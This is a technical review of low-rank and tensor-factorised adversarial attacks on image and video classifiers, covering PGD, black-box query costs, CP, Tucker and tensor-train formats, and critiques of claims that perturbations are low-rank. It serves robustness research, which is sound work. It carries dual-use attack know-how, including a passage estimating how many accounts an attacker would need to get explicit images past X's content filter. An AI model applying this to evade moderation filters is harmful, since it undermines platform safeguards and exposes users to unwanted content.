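# Low-rank and tensor-factorised adversarial perturbations: what they save and where the savings end

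## Adversarial perturbations and what it costs to find them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most research on the subject uses images. A classifier for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels reads three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker may change all of them, as long as the overall change stays small, and searches for a combination of changes that makes the model choose a wrong label.

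Low-rank and tensor-factorised attacks shrink the search for an adversarial perturbation by building the perturbation from a few small factors. The attacker chooses only hundreds or thousands of numbers, then multiplies the factors to get the full perturbation. How much work this saves depends on how much the search would take without factorisation.

### Size limits, goals and access

Let x be the image, y its correct label and δ the perturbation. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) defines δ as adversarial if the classifier's output for x + δ differs from y and the size of δ stays below a budget ε. The two most common measures of size are the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value, and the l2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. An l2 budget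 therefore allows larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to all of them.

A perturbation can meet an l-infinity budget and still exceed an l2 budget used for the same dataset. A common l-infinity budget for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is 0.05, or about 13 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. A perturbation that changes all 150,528 values in an image by that much has an l2 norm of about 19.4 (0.05 times the square root of 150,528). *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses an l2 threshold for ImageNet that is about 12.3 for an image of this size, so this perturbation would exceed it.

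An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, but a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, which is much harder when there are many classes. In *GuidedRay* (2026), Yuan, Shen and colleagues measured this difficulty by moving an image along directions built from randomly chosen images outside the target class and checking whether the model ever gave the target label. It did for 21% of the directions on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and for 0.5% on ImageNet.

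Attacks differ, lastly, in what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Each submission is one query. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual division of black-box attacks into score-based attacks, where the model returns confidence scores for the classes, and decision-based attacks, where it returns only the top label. Many papers call these settings "soft-label" and "hard-label".

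### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label, and changes the image so as to raise it. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, write one round as

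$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\big(x_k+\tau\,N(\nabla_x \ell(x_k,y))\big),$$

where ℓ is the loss, N a normalisation, τ the step size and Π the projection. Taken apart, the round goes like this:

1. Run the current image through the model and compute the loss.
2. Run backpropagation to obtain the gradient of the loss with respect to the image: 150,528 slopes, one for each value.
3. Normalise the gradient. Under an l-infinity budget the usual choice is to keep only the signs, so that every value moves by the same amount.
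4. Take a step of size τ in that direction. The step goes uphill, despite the name, because the attacker wants the loss to rise.
5. Project back into the allowed range. Under l-infinity this means clipping each value to within ε of the original; under l2 it means shrinking the whole perturbation until its length is at most ε. The values must also remain valid brightnesses between 0 and 1.

Suppose one value starts at 0.40, with ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.02, and its slope stays positive. The first two steps move it to 0.42 and then 0.44. The third would move it to 0.46, but the projection returns it to 0.45. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε instead.

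Each round takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. The backward pass computes all 150,528 slopes at once, but a black-box attacker cannot run it.

### Estimating slopes from scores

An attacker who sees scores can still compute a loss. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) uses the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels. The attack succeeds once the margin is negative. The attacker doesn't have the slope of the loss, and the standard way to estimate it is by finite differences, which means changing the input slightly, querying again, and dividing the change in the loss by the size of the change in the input.

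Early attacks did this one value at a time. With F for the loss and e_i for a change to the i-th value alone, the estimate is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{F(x+h e_i)-F(x-h e_i)}{2h},$$

which takes two queries. For a 224 by 224 image that makes 301,056 queries for one full gradient, and PGD wants a fresh gradient in every round. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, nudged all the values together along a random direction u instead. The slope along u, multiplied by u, is a crude estimate of the whole gradient:

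$$\frac{F(x+\beta u)-F(x)}{\beta}\,u.$$

Averaging over q random directions improves the gradient estimate but requires q + 1 queries. The estimate gets worse as the number of values grows, so a method that searches over fewer values could do better.

Some score-based attacks don't estimate the gradient. Square Attack adds coloured squares of various sizes at random until the model misclassifies the image. This kind of random search is a strong baseline, so beating only the value-by-value gradient estimator is weak evidence for a new method.

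### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Finite differences on the output fail when the model returns only a label, because a tiny nudge almost never changes it. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, found a quantity that does respond to small changes. They pick a direction θ and ask how far the image has to travel along it before the label flips:

$$g(\theta)=\min\Big\{\lambda>0:\ f\Big(x+\lambda\frac{\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}\Big)\neq y\Big\}.$$

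Here f is the label the model returns. The label changes abruptly, but the distance g(θ) usually changes gradually as the direction θ turns, so an attacker can estimate the slopes of g and turn θ towards the nearest part of the boundary. For a targeted attack, the condition becomes f = t, where t is the desired label. Attacks designed for l-infinity budgets, such as RayS and GuidedRay, restrict the direction to entries of +1 and −1 and do not divide it by its length, so the distance equals the l-infinity size of the perturbation.

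Each value of g takes several queries to find. Cheng and colleagues first step outwards in equal increments until the label changes, then repeatedly halve the interval in which the change occurred, using one query per check. The halving alone takes ten queries to narrow an interval of length 1 to less than 0.001. They averaged over 20 random directions for each gradient estimate, which requires 21 values of g. At an assumed ten queries per value, one noisy estimate takes 210 queries, before any queries to choose the step size. On a ResNet-50 classifier for ImageNet, the full attack used 71,100 queries to reach an average l2 distortion of 6.98, and 237,342 to reach 3.11.

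*Sign-OPT* (2019) greatly reduced the number of queries needed for each comparison by estimating only the sign of the slope, not its size. To compare a slightly turned direction with the current one, the attacker submits the image at the old distance along the new direction. If the label is still correct, the boundary lies farther away in that direction; if the label has flipped, it lies no farther, so a single query gives the sign. Ma and colleagues point out that this makes the gradient estimate considerably less accurate, so the attack may need more rounds even though each round uses fewer queries.

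### Queries, gradient passes, memory and time

"Efficient" can refer to four different costs in this literature, and an attack can lower one while raising another.

Queries are the easiest to count, but the reported figures can still mislead. One iteration may use several queries, so iteration counts understate the number of queries. Averages and medians normally cover only successful attacks, which makes weak methods look better. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, compared decision-based attacks on ResNet-50 with a limit of 1,000 queries per image. One version of the Bounce attack had a median of 8 queries, against 36 for their own DPAttack. But Bounce fooled the model on 22% of the images, against 97.5% for DPAttack, so its median excluded the hard images.

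A gradient pass is a forward and backward run through a model whose parameters the attacker holds. PGD consists almost entirely of gradient passes. Black-box attackers also run them if they use a surrogate, a model of their own that stands in for the attacked one. At 2,000 queries against a vision transformer, Sign-OPT reaches a mean l2 distortion of 25.3, while the surrogate-based attack of Ma and colleagues reaches 11.3. Every round of their attack runs a binary search and a gradient computation on each of two surrogates, and the query count excludes this work.

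The perturbation itself takes about 0.6 megabytes of memory at four bytes per value, or three times that if the optimiser also keeps two running averages for each value. Backpropagation must also store the intermediate results of the network's layers, which take far more memory in a large image model. Representing the perturbation with fewer numbers reduces the memory needed for the perturbation and its running averages, but not for these intermediate results.

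The query count does not determine wall-clock time either. RIBA, the attack by Krone and colleagues, needs a median of 50 queries against a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 67 for Square Attack. But it makes 160 training updates to two small models of its own between queries, so 50 queries involve roughly 8,000 updates. To keep the computation manageable on ImageNet, Krone and colleagues searched for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it. Wall-clock time also depends on whether queries can run in parallel. An attacker can submit twenty random perturbations at once, but each step of a binary search depends on the previous answer.

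### Who needs attacks to be cheap

Queries are usually the scarce resource for an attacker outside the company that runs the model, and commercial services charge for them. These charges also limit researchers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested four commercial image-labelling services but ran only one competing attack on them because of the price.

An attacker may run into a platform's account rules before running out of money. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) considers someone trying to get explicit images past the filter of the social network X. The filter would flag about half the queries of a typical decision-based attack, so if X suspends an account after ten violations, the attacker loses it after about 20 posts. Attacks that try to avoid flagged queries can need a million unflagged queries for every hundred flagged. The paper estimates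 that this would take about 400 accounts, given X's limit of 2,400 posts a day. Operators can also look for suspiciously similar queries, as the defence Blacklight does, although Blacklight detected none of the DPAttack runs.

Defenders also want attacks that need less computation, because adversarial training uses them repeatedly. Developers generate new adversarial images in every pass through the training data and train the model on them. A ten-step PGD attack adds ten gradient passes to the one that ordinary training needs, which is consistent with the estimate by Liu, Shi and colleagues that adversarial training increases computation by about an order of magnitude. The number of queries doesn't matter in this setting, so an attack is more efficient only if it reduces gradient passes, memory or time.

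Evaluators face a different risk, because an inefficient attack makes a weak model look strong. Tu and colleagues warned of this in 2018, and the ResNet-50 comparison contains an example. HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), a widely used decision-based attack, fooled the model on 20.5% of images within 1,000 queries. An evaluator who relied on it would have recorded the model as robust on about four in five images, although DPAttack fooled it on nearly all of them under the same limits. Raising the limit to 5,000 queries increased HSJA's success rate only to 21%.

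### How many queries current attacks need

The first decision-based attack, Boundary Attack, needed more than 100,000 queries per ImageNet image. Salmani and colleagues estimate that later attacks need ten to a thousand times fewer. The 2026 figures below are all for ImageNet models and l-infinity budgets.

| Feedback and goal | Attack | Model and budget | Success and queries | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
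| Scores, untargeted | Square Attack | Inception-v3, 0.05 | 99.6%, 221 queries on average | Krone and colleagues |
| Label only, untargeted | DPAttack | ResNet-50, 0.05 | 55% within 50 queries, 75% within 200, 100% within 3,000 | Liu, Zhang and colleagues |
| Label only, untargeted | GuidedRay | DenseNet-121, 0.03 | 68% within 1,000, 94% within 5,000 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Label only, targeted | GuidedRay | DenseNet-121, 0.2 | 25% within 1,000, 40% within 5,000 | Yuan and colleagues |

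The models and budgets differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the attacks, but they do show that a common rule of thumb is out of date. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still repeats the rule that score-based attacks need dozens of queries and decision-based attacks need thousands. Untargeted attacks with a budget of 0.05 can now succeed on about half the images within a few dozen queries using labels alone, so a query-saving method can reduce the number only slightly there.

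Targeted attacks are harder. The 40% in the last row was reached with a budget nearly seven times as large as in the row above and one example image of the target class; 30 example images raise it to 77%. Attacks that minimise l2 distortion also still need many queries. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the mean distortion of the best targeted attack on the vision transformer was still falling late in the run, from 9.1 at 15,000 queries to 7.5 at 20,000.

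## What it means for a perturbation to be low-rank

A perturbation for a 224 by 224 colour photograph consists of three 224 by 224 matrices, one each for red, green and blue. The rank of these matrices determines how small the attack's factors can be.

### Matrix rank and singular values

Multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers gives a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&5&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&5&-1\\6&10&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

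Every row of the result is a multiple of (3, 5, −1), and every column is a multiple of (1, 2). A matrix like this has rank 1. In general, the rank of a matrix is the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to it. A 224 by 224 matrix can have rank up to 224.

The singular value decomposition, or SVD, splits any matrix A into such products and puts them in order of size:

$$A=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0.$$

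The columns u₁, u₂ and so on have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same holds for the rows. The numbers σ are the singular values. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, and their squares add up to the squared l2 norm of the matrix. Keeping only the first k terms gives the closest matrix of rank k, a result Kolda and Bader credit to Eckart and Young in *Tensor Decompositions and Applications*. If the singular values are 10, 3 and 1, their squares add up to 110, so the first term alone keeps 100/110, or 91%, of the squared l2 norm.

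Exact low rank is easily lost, because adding a little random noise to every pixel almost always raises the rank to 224, even though the picture hardly changes. Oseledets (2011), in *Tensor-Train Decomposition*, remarks that exactly low-rank matrices rarely appear in practical computations, and works with approximations instead. A claim that a perturbation is "approximately low-rank" should therefore state how many singular values it counts and what share of the squared length they hold.

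The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco, 2024) uses it, averaged over the colour channels, as a second measure of perturbation size. For a rank-1 matrix, the nuclear norm equals the l2 norm. If the same l2 norm is spread evenly over 224 singular values, the nuclear norm is about 15 times as large (the square root of 224). A nuclear-norm budget therefore allows a low-rank perturbation to have a much larger l2 norm than one with many equal singular values.

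### Two thin matrices for each colour

LoRa-PGD, the attack that Savostianova and colleagues propose, writes the perturbation of colour channel c as

$$\delta_c=U_cV_c,$$

where U has 224 rows and r columns, and V has r rows and 224 columns. The product has rank r at most, whatever numbers the attack puts into U and V, so the attack needs no separate step to enforce the limit.

Each channel takes 224r numbers for U and 224r for V, so three channels take 1,344r. The attacker chooses 1,344 numbers at rank 1 and 13,440 at rank 10, instead of 150,528. At r = 112 the count reaches 150,528 and there is no saving, and above that rank the factors take up more space than the perturbation itself. For a matrix with M rows and N columns, the break-even rank is MN/(M + N). If the matrix is square, this is half the side length, which is 16 for the 32 by 32 images of CIFAR-10.

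Savostianova and colleagues state ranks as percentages of the shorter side and test values from 10% to 50%. Because there are two factors, a rank of 10% takes about 20% as many numbers as the original perturbation, and a rank of 50% takes as many as the original. The memory formula of Liu, Shi and colleagues has the same break-even point. For adversarial training on B images at once, each with c channels of m by m pixels, they put the saving at 3Bcm(m − 2r) numbers, where r is the rank and the 3 covers the perturbation and the optimiser's two running averages. The saving is zero at r = m/2.

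### Why low-rank matrices form a curved set

A linear subspace is a set of perturbations that an attacker can add together or rescale without leaving the set. The perturbations that change only the top half of an image form a subspace, but the matrices of rank r or less don't, because the sum of two of them can have rank 2r. For example, a perturbation that brightens only the top left pixel has rank 1, and so does one that brightens only the bottom right pixel. Their average brightens both pixels by half as much and has rank 2, so the straight line between two rank-1 matrices can run outside the rank-1 set.

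The matrices of exactly rank r form a smooth manifold, a curved surface inside the space of all matrices. Its dimension is r(M + N − r), which is less than the r(M + N) numbers in the two factors. *On characteristic rank for matrix and tensor completion* (2020) attributes the difference to the fact that the factors are not unique. Any invertible r by r matrix G and its inverse can be inserted between them without changing the perturbation, since (UG)(G⁻¹V) = UV, and G has r² entries. At the break-even rank of 112, the factors for one channel hold 50,176 numbers, as many as the channel has pixels. They still can't produce every perturbation, because the manifold has only 112 × 336 = 37,632 dimensions.

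The curvature also affects how an attack moves. From a rank-1 perturbation uvᵀ, the small changes that stay within the set (to first order) have the form ubᵀ + cvᵀ, where b is a new row pattern for the old column u and c is a new column pattern for the old row v. That gives 447 independent directions per channel, out of 50,176. These directions depend on u and v, so they change as the attack proceeds, whereas an attack confined to a fixed 447-dimensional subspace has the same directions at every step. No linear subspace short of the full space contains the rank-1 set, because the set includes every single-pixel perturbation, and those span the full space.

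### Factorising a whole video

A video has four indices instead of two: row i, column j, colour channel c and frame t. Arrays with more than two indices are usually called tensors, and their indices are called modes. A clip of 16 frames, each 112 by 112 pixels with three colour channels, holds 112 × 112 × 3 × 16 = 602,112 values.

An attacker could treat each colour of each frame as a separate matrix. There are 48 such matrices, and each takes 224 numbers at rank 1, for a total of 10,752. This uses structure within a frame but not similarity between frames or colours. Tensor formats factorise all four modes together.

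The CP format (short for CANDECOMP/PARAFAC, two older names for it) extends the column-times-row product directly. One rank-1 term is a product of four vectors, and R terms add up to the perturbation:

$$\mathcal{E}(i,j,c,t)=\sum_{k=1}^{R}a_k(i)\,b_k(j)\,p_k(c)\,q_k(t).$$

This takes R(112 + 112 + 3 + 16) = 243R numbers, so 243 at rank 1 and 972 at rank 4. *TenAd* (Haghjooei and Rezghi, 2025) uses the rank-1 version to attack video classifiers. A rank-1 perturbation can only repeat a single spatial pattern in every frame and colour, varying its strength and sign. For a colour photograph, CP at rank 1 is stricter than LoRa-PGD at rank 1, which can give red, green and blue unrelated patterns. CP needs 451 numbers there, and LoRa-PGD needs 1,344.

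The Tucker format keeps a short list of patterns for each mode and adds a small core array g, which sets how strongly each combination of patterns appears:

$$\mathcal{E}(i,j,c,t)=\sum_{p,q,s,w}g_{pqsw}\,a_p(i)\,b_q(j)\,e_s(c)\,f_w(t).$$

A Tucker decomposition has a separate rank for each mode. With four row patterns, four column patterns, three colour patterns and four time patterns, the core holds 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 192 numbers and the patterns hold 448 + 448 + 9 + 64 = 969, for a total of 1,161. The colour rank never needs to exceed three because there are only three colours. The smallest possible rank for a mode is the ordinary matrix rank of the tensor after it is rearranged into a matrix with that mode as its rows and everything else as its columns. For the colour mode of the clip, that matrix has 3 rows and 200,704 columns.

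The tensor-train format has a chain of small matrices:

$$\mathcal{E}(i,j,c,t)=G_1(i)\,G_2(j)\,G_3(c)\,G_4(t).$$

Each value of the perturbation is the product of four matrices, one each for the row, column, colour and frame, multiplied in that order. G₁(i) has a single row and G₄(t) a single column, so the product is a single number. With all inner sizes equal to 4, the tensor train stores 112 × 4 + 4 × 112 × 4 + 4 × 3 × 4 + 4 × 16 = 2,352 numbers. *Optimization on the Extended Tensor-Train Manifold with Shared Factors* (Molozhavenko and Rakhuba, 2025) describes its ranks, which are again the ranks of matrices made by rearranging the array. Here the first one, two or three modes form the rows and the remaining modes form the columns. For an array with only two modes, the tensor train is the UV factorisation.

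| Perturbation of the clip | Numbers to choose | Share of the full count |
|---|---|---|
| No factorisation | 602,112 | 100% |
| Separate rank-1 matrix for each frame and colour | 10,752 | 1.8% |
| CP, rank 1 | 243 | 0.04% |
| CP, rank 4 | 972 | 0.16% |
| Tucker, ranks (4, 4, 3, 4) | 1,161 | 0.19% |
| Tensor train, ranks 4 | 2,352 | 0.39% |

The last three rows all have "rank 4" in some sense, but they describe different sets of perturbations. Every CP perturbation of rank 4 also fits the Tucker and tensor-train formats in the table. The reverse isn't true, so the additional numbers give the attacker more choice. The tensor-train count also depends on the order of the modes. Most of the 2,352 numbers are in the second link of the chain, where a mode of length 112 has a rank of 4 on both sides. If the two long modes go at the ends, with colour and time between them, the count falls to 448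 + 48 + 256 + 448 = 1,200. This also changes the set of perturbations, because the ranks then refer to different rearrangements of the video.

A white dot that moves diagonally, one row and one column per frame, takes far fewer numbers to store in some formats than in others. Each frame has rank 1, but the clip has CP rank 16 because no frame repeats the pattern of another. CP is still the most compact of the three formats for this perturbation, at 3,888 numbers. An exact Tucker version takes 7,939, mainly because of the core, and an exact tensor train in the original order takes 31,488.

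### Difficulties with CP rank and with many modes

Computing the CP rank of a tensor is NP-hard, whereas an SVD quickly gives the rank of a matrix. SVDs also give the Tucker and tensor-train ranks, which are the ranks of matrices formed by rearranging the tensor's entries. The difficulty of computing CP rank matters only to someone who has a finished perturbation and wants to know its rank. It doesn't affect an attacker, because the attack fixes the number of terms in advance and builds the perturbation from them.

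Approximation is a problem for attackers as well. A matrix always has a closest matrix of rank k, but a tensor may have no closest tensor of CP rank k. Kolda and Bader give a general example, and a gradual brightening across a video is a simple case of it. Let the perturbation at row i, column j and frame t be proportional to i + j + t. It takes three rank-1 terms to write this exactly. Two terms can come as close as one likes:

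$$\alpha\Big(1+\frac{i}{\alpha}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{j}{\alpha}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{t}{\alpha}\Big)-\alpha=i+j+t+\frac{ij+it+jt}{\alpha}+\frac{ijt}{\alpha^2}.$$

As α grows, the error shrinks towards zero, while the two terms become huge and almost cancel. An optimiser searching for the best rank-2 approximation can therefore push its factors towards infinity even though the perturbation they form stays small. Limiting the size of the finished perturbation doesn't prevent this. According to Kolda and Bader's survey, arrays with no best approximation are not rare for at least some ranks. The problem doesn't arise for CP rank 1, which has only one term, or for tensor trains, for which Oseledets proved that a best approximation with bounded ranks always exists.

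Tucker's core is small with only four modes but becomes unmanageable with many, which is the main reason for using tensor trains. *Tensor Train Decomposition for Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Chertkov and Oseledets, 2023) applies them to an attack that selects a set of important pixels and, for each one, either reduces the colour saturation, leaves the pixel alone, or raises the brightness. A table with one entry for every combination has one mode per pixel, so for 100 pixels it would have 3¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A Tucker core with only two patterns per mode would still hold 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, but a tensor train with ranks of 5 needs 7,380.

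The tensor train in this attack stores the probabilities with which the attacker tries each combination, not the perturbation itself, which can have a high matrix rank if the selected pixels are scattered. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "tensor-train" in a paper's title which array was compressed.

### Three properties that share a name

"Low-rank" is similarly ambiguous in papers on images. So far, it has meant that the pixel array of a single perturbation, treated as a matrix, has few large singular values.

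Some authors instead mean that many perturbations lie in, or close to, one small linear subspace. This can be checked by flattening each perturbation into a list of 150,528 numbers, stacking the lists into a matrix and finding its rank. The result doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged in rows and columns. If every perturbation in a collection is a multiple of the same random noise pattern, the collection has only one dimension, yet each perturbation almost certainly has matrix rank 224. The single-pixel perturbations each have matrix rank 1, but together they span the whole space.

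A perturbation may also consist of low spatial frequencies, meaning it varies slowly from one pixel to the next. The waves used to describe frequencies are the same for every image, while the patterns in an SVD come from the matrix itself and can have any shape.

Liu, Shi and colleagues use "low-rank" in more than one of these senses. Their mathematical argument is about subspaces. A classifier with C classes has C scores, each with a slope for every pixel. The gradient that PGD follows is a weighted sum of these C slope images, so at any input it lies in a subspace of at most C dimensions, or 1,000 out of 150,528 for ImageNet. The slope images can have any matrix rank, so the argument puts no limit on the singular values of a colour channel. Yet the researchers measure those singular values. Their attack uses neither kind of rank directly. It searches the compressed layer of an autoencoder,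 a neural network that squeezes gradients into a small grid of numbers and expands them again, and the expanded patterns need not have low matrix rank or lie in a small linear subspace. Only experiments can show whether real perturbations have any of these properties, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

One common construction has all three properties, which may add to the confusion. Krone and colleagues search for a 32 by 32 perturbation and enlarge it to full size. The usual ways of enlarging an image process the rows and columns separately, multiplying the small matrix by a fixed matrix on each side. The result is smooth, has rank at most 32 in each channel, and lies in a fixed subspace of 1,024 dimensions per channel. Restricting a perturbation to the lowest 32 horizontal and 32 vertical frequencies imposes the same limits on rank and dimension. A perturbation that is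 low-frequency in this sense is therefore also low-rank, but a low-rank perturbation need not be low-frequency.

### Testing the definitions on simple patterns

A few artificial perturbations of one 224 by 224 channel make the difference between rank and frequency plain.

| Pattern | Pixels changed | Matrix rank | Spatial frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform brightness shift | 50,176 | 1 | zero only |
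| Single pixel | 1 | 1 | all, equally |
| Checkerboard of +ε and −ε | 50,176 | 1 | the highest only |
| Smooth diagonal wave | nearly all | 2 | low |
| Diagonal line, one pixel wide | 224 | 224 | lowest to highest |

A low-rank perturbation can have high frequency. A checkerboard whose value at row i and column j is ε(−1)ⁱ(−1)ʲ is a column times a row, so it has rank 1, although no pattern on the grid varies faster. LoRa-PGD can produce it with r = 1, but an attack restricted to low frequencies can't. (A checkerboard that alternates between +ε and 0 has rank 2, since it is the sum of a uniform shift of ε/2 and a checkerboard of ±ε/2.) Singular values are therefore not frequencies in general, although Savostianova and colleagues describe them as the frequencies of the image. In photographs, low rank and low frequency often go together, because most of a photograph's content is smooth and the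 leading singular patterns tend to be smooth as well.

The difference arises because singular values do not depend on which pixels are neighbours. Moving all the even-numbered rows of the checkerboard to the top and all the even-numbered columns to the left turns it into four solid blocks of 112 by 112 pixels. This shifts the frequencies from the highest possible to mostly low ones but leaves the singular values unchanged.

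A perturbation can change few pixels and still have full rank, as the diagonal line does. Each of its 224 pixels has a row and a column to itself, so all 224 singular values are equal. The best rank-1 approximation therefore keeps only 1/224 of the squared length, and an approximation at the break-even rank of 112 keeps only half. Tilting a horizontal line onto the diagonal raises its rank from 1 to the maximum, 224. Smooth diagonal patterns can still have low rank. A diagonal wave has rank 2, because cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Low-rank formats suit patterns that line up with the pixel grid, such as the solid squares that Square Attack adds, each of which has rank 1 in every colour channel.

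Rank is also unrelated to size. Haghjooei and Rezghi point out that a video perturbation in which every value is 1 still has rank 1 when multiplied by 256. They report that adding the multiplied version made the classifier fail while the frames looked almost unchanged, and conclude that average pixel change is a poor measure of visibility. The example supports this less than it seems to, because on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a shift of 256 would turn every pixel white. The frames can look alike only if the software rescales the values or lets them wrap around.

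Keeping pixel values within their valid range can also break a rank limit. LoRa-PGD multiplies its factors, adds the result to the image and then clips each value to between 0 and 1. Suppose the perturbation adds 0.05 to every pixel, so it has rank 1, and one pixel is already fully bright. Clipping leaves that pixel unchanged, so the change that reaches the model is 0.05 everywhere except at that pixel, where it is 0. This change has rank 2. Clipping a photograph with many very bright or very dark pixels can raise the rank much further, even though the attacker still chose only 1,344 numbers.

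## Whether adversarial perturbations really are low-rank

A rank limit does little to weaken an attack if effective perturbations have low rank anyway. Liu, Shi and colleagues argue that they do, and offer a proof and measurements.

### The row-space argument

Take a classifier that computes a score f_k(x) for each of C classes. Its Jacobian J(x) is a table with C rows, and row k lists how fast score k rises with each pixel value. For an ImageNet model, the table has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. The argument runs as follows:

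1. The attacker wants the perturbation δ with the smallest l2 norm that lifts some wrong score to the level of the correct one.
2. For a small δ, the network is nearly linear, so f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ.
3. Let y be the correct class and k the wrong class with the highest score. The attacker has to close the gap m = f_y(x) − f_k(x). The difference between two rows, w = J_k(x) − J_y(x), gives the rate at which each pixel closes it, so δ must satisfy w·δ ≥ m.
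4. The shortest δ that does so points along w:

$$\delta^{*}=\frac{m}{\lVert w\rVert_2^{2}}\,w.$$

5. Since w combines two rows of the Jacobian, δ* lies in the space that the rows span, which has at most C dimensions.
6. The same limit holds for each gradient that PGD computes, since it is a weighted sum of the rows at the current image.

For a 2 by 2 pixel image with m = 1, suppose w is 3 at the top left, 4 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. Then δ* is 0.12 at the top left and 0.16 at the bottom right, and its length is 0.2.

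The argument depends most on step 2. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) describes how linearity fails in a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. The network is exactly linear, up to a constant, until some unit switches on or off. Each switch adds a column-times-row product to the Jacobian, so the Jacobian's rows gradually change as the perturbation grows.

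The linear approximation still seems to hold well at the perturbation sizes attackers use. If a model is linear, an attack that may change only a random share s of the pixel values needs 1/√s times the l2 budget of an attack that may change all of them to succeed equally often. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested this by running PGD against a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images. After they rescaled the budgets by √s, the success curves for different shares nearly coincided.

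Step 3 contains a slip, because the wrong class with the highest score need not be the nearest. A class with a gap of 2 and a w of length 1 is 2 away, while one with a gap of 3 and a w of length 2 is 1.5 away. The slip is harmless because the shortest perturbation is a multiple of a difference between two rows, whichever class is nearest.

### What the argument leaves open

The conclusion is roughly right but less informative than it seems. Every perturbation, including random noise, lies in a one-dimensional subspace, the line through it and the origin. Knowing that δ* lies in some 1,000-dimensional subspace helps only an attacker who knows which subspace it is. A black-box attacker doesn't have the rows of J(x), and a white-box attacker can compute w directly without searching the subspace.

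The subspace also changes, because the Jacobian differs from image to image and from one PGD step to the next. The limit of C dimensions applies to each Jacobian separately. On ImageNet, 151 images with unrelated Jacobians would be enough to span all 150,528 dimensions. PGD with an l-infinity budget leaves even the subspace of the current step, because it keeps only the signs of the gradient, and the signs of a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows are generally not a weighted sum of those rows.

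Matrix rank is a separate property. In the 2 by 2 example, δ* lies on a single line but has matrix rank 2, the highest possible. Taking signs can also raise the rank. Suppose the gradient at row i and column j is i − j + ½, a smooth ramp of rank 2. Its signs are +1 on and below the diagonal and −1 above it, and the matrix of signs has rank 224. Liu, Shi and colleagues nevertheless cite step 6 as the reason why two thin matrices can replace the perturbation in adversarial training. That replacement needs low matrix rank, which step 6 doesn't establish, so it has to be justified by measurements.

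### Singular values of attacked images

Savostianova and colleagues compared the singular values of images before and after a PGD attack. They averaged the relative changes over 5,000 attacked images, for standard and adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They found that the attack mostly affected only part of the spectrum, and inferred that the perturbations are approximately low-rank.

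Liu, Shi and colleagues attacked 1,000 random images per setting with PGD and with C&W, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. On ImageNet they tested a ResNet-50, an EfficientNet, a vision transformer and an adversarially trained WideResNet-50. They tested another ResNet-50 on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. About 70% of the relative changes were near zero on ImageNet and about 80% on CUB-200. The changes clustered more tightly around zero for the adversarially trained model.

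Neither result shows that the perturbation has low rank. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the right, with the last column wrapping round to the front, only reorders its columns, so its singular values stay the same. The difference between the original and shifted photographs can still have rank 223.

Small perturbations of any kind also tend to produce the reported pattern. Kumar (2018), in *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, applied two standard results to attacked images. No singular value can change by more than the largest singular value of the perturbation E, and for small perturbations

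$$\hat s_i\approx s_i+u_i^{\top}E\,v_i,$$

where u_i and v_i are the image's own singular vectors. Large singular values therefore change little in relative terms, and small ones can change a lot. Consider random noise with an l2 norm of 2.27, the median for C&W in the experiments of Liu, Shi and colleagues. Its largest singular value is below 0.2 in each colour channel, while a mid-grey channel has a singular value of 112. Even a singular value of 1 would typically change by only about 1%. Noise of full rank would thus leave many relative changes near zero, and both sets of plots show only attacked images, with no noise for comparison.

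Savostianova and colleagues report changes mainly in the smaller singular values, where Kumar's formula predicts large relative changes for any small perturbation. If anything, a rise across many small singular values suggests that a perturbation is spread out. For example, *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (November 2026) reports experiments that added several kinds of perturbation, matched in size, to MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures. Pixel noise consistently raised the number of singular values needed to hold 90% or 95% of an image's squared length.

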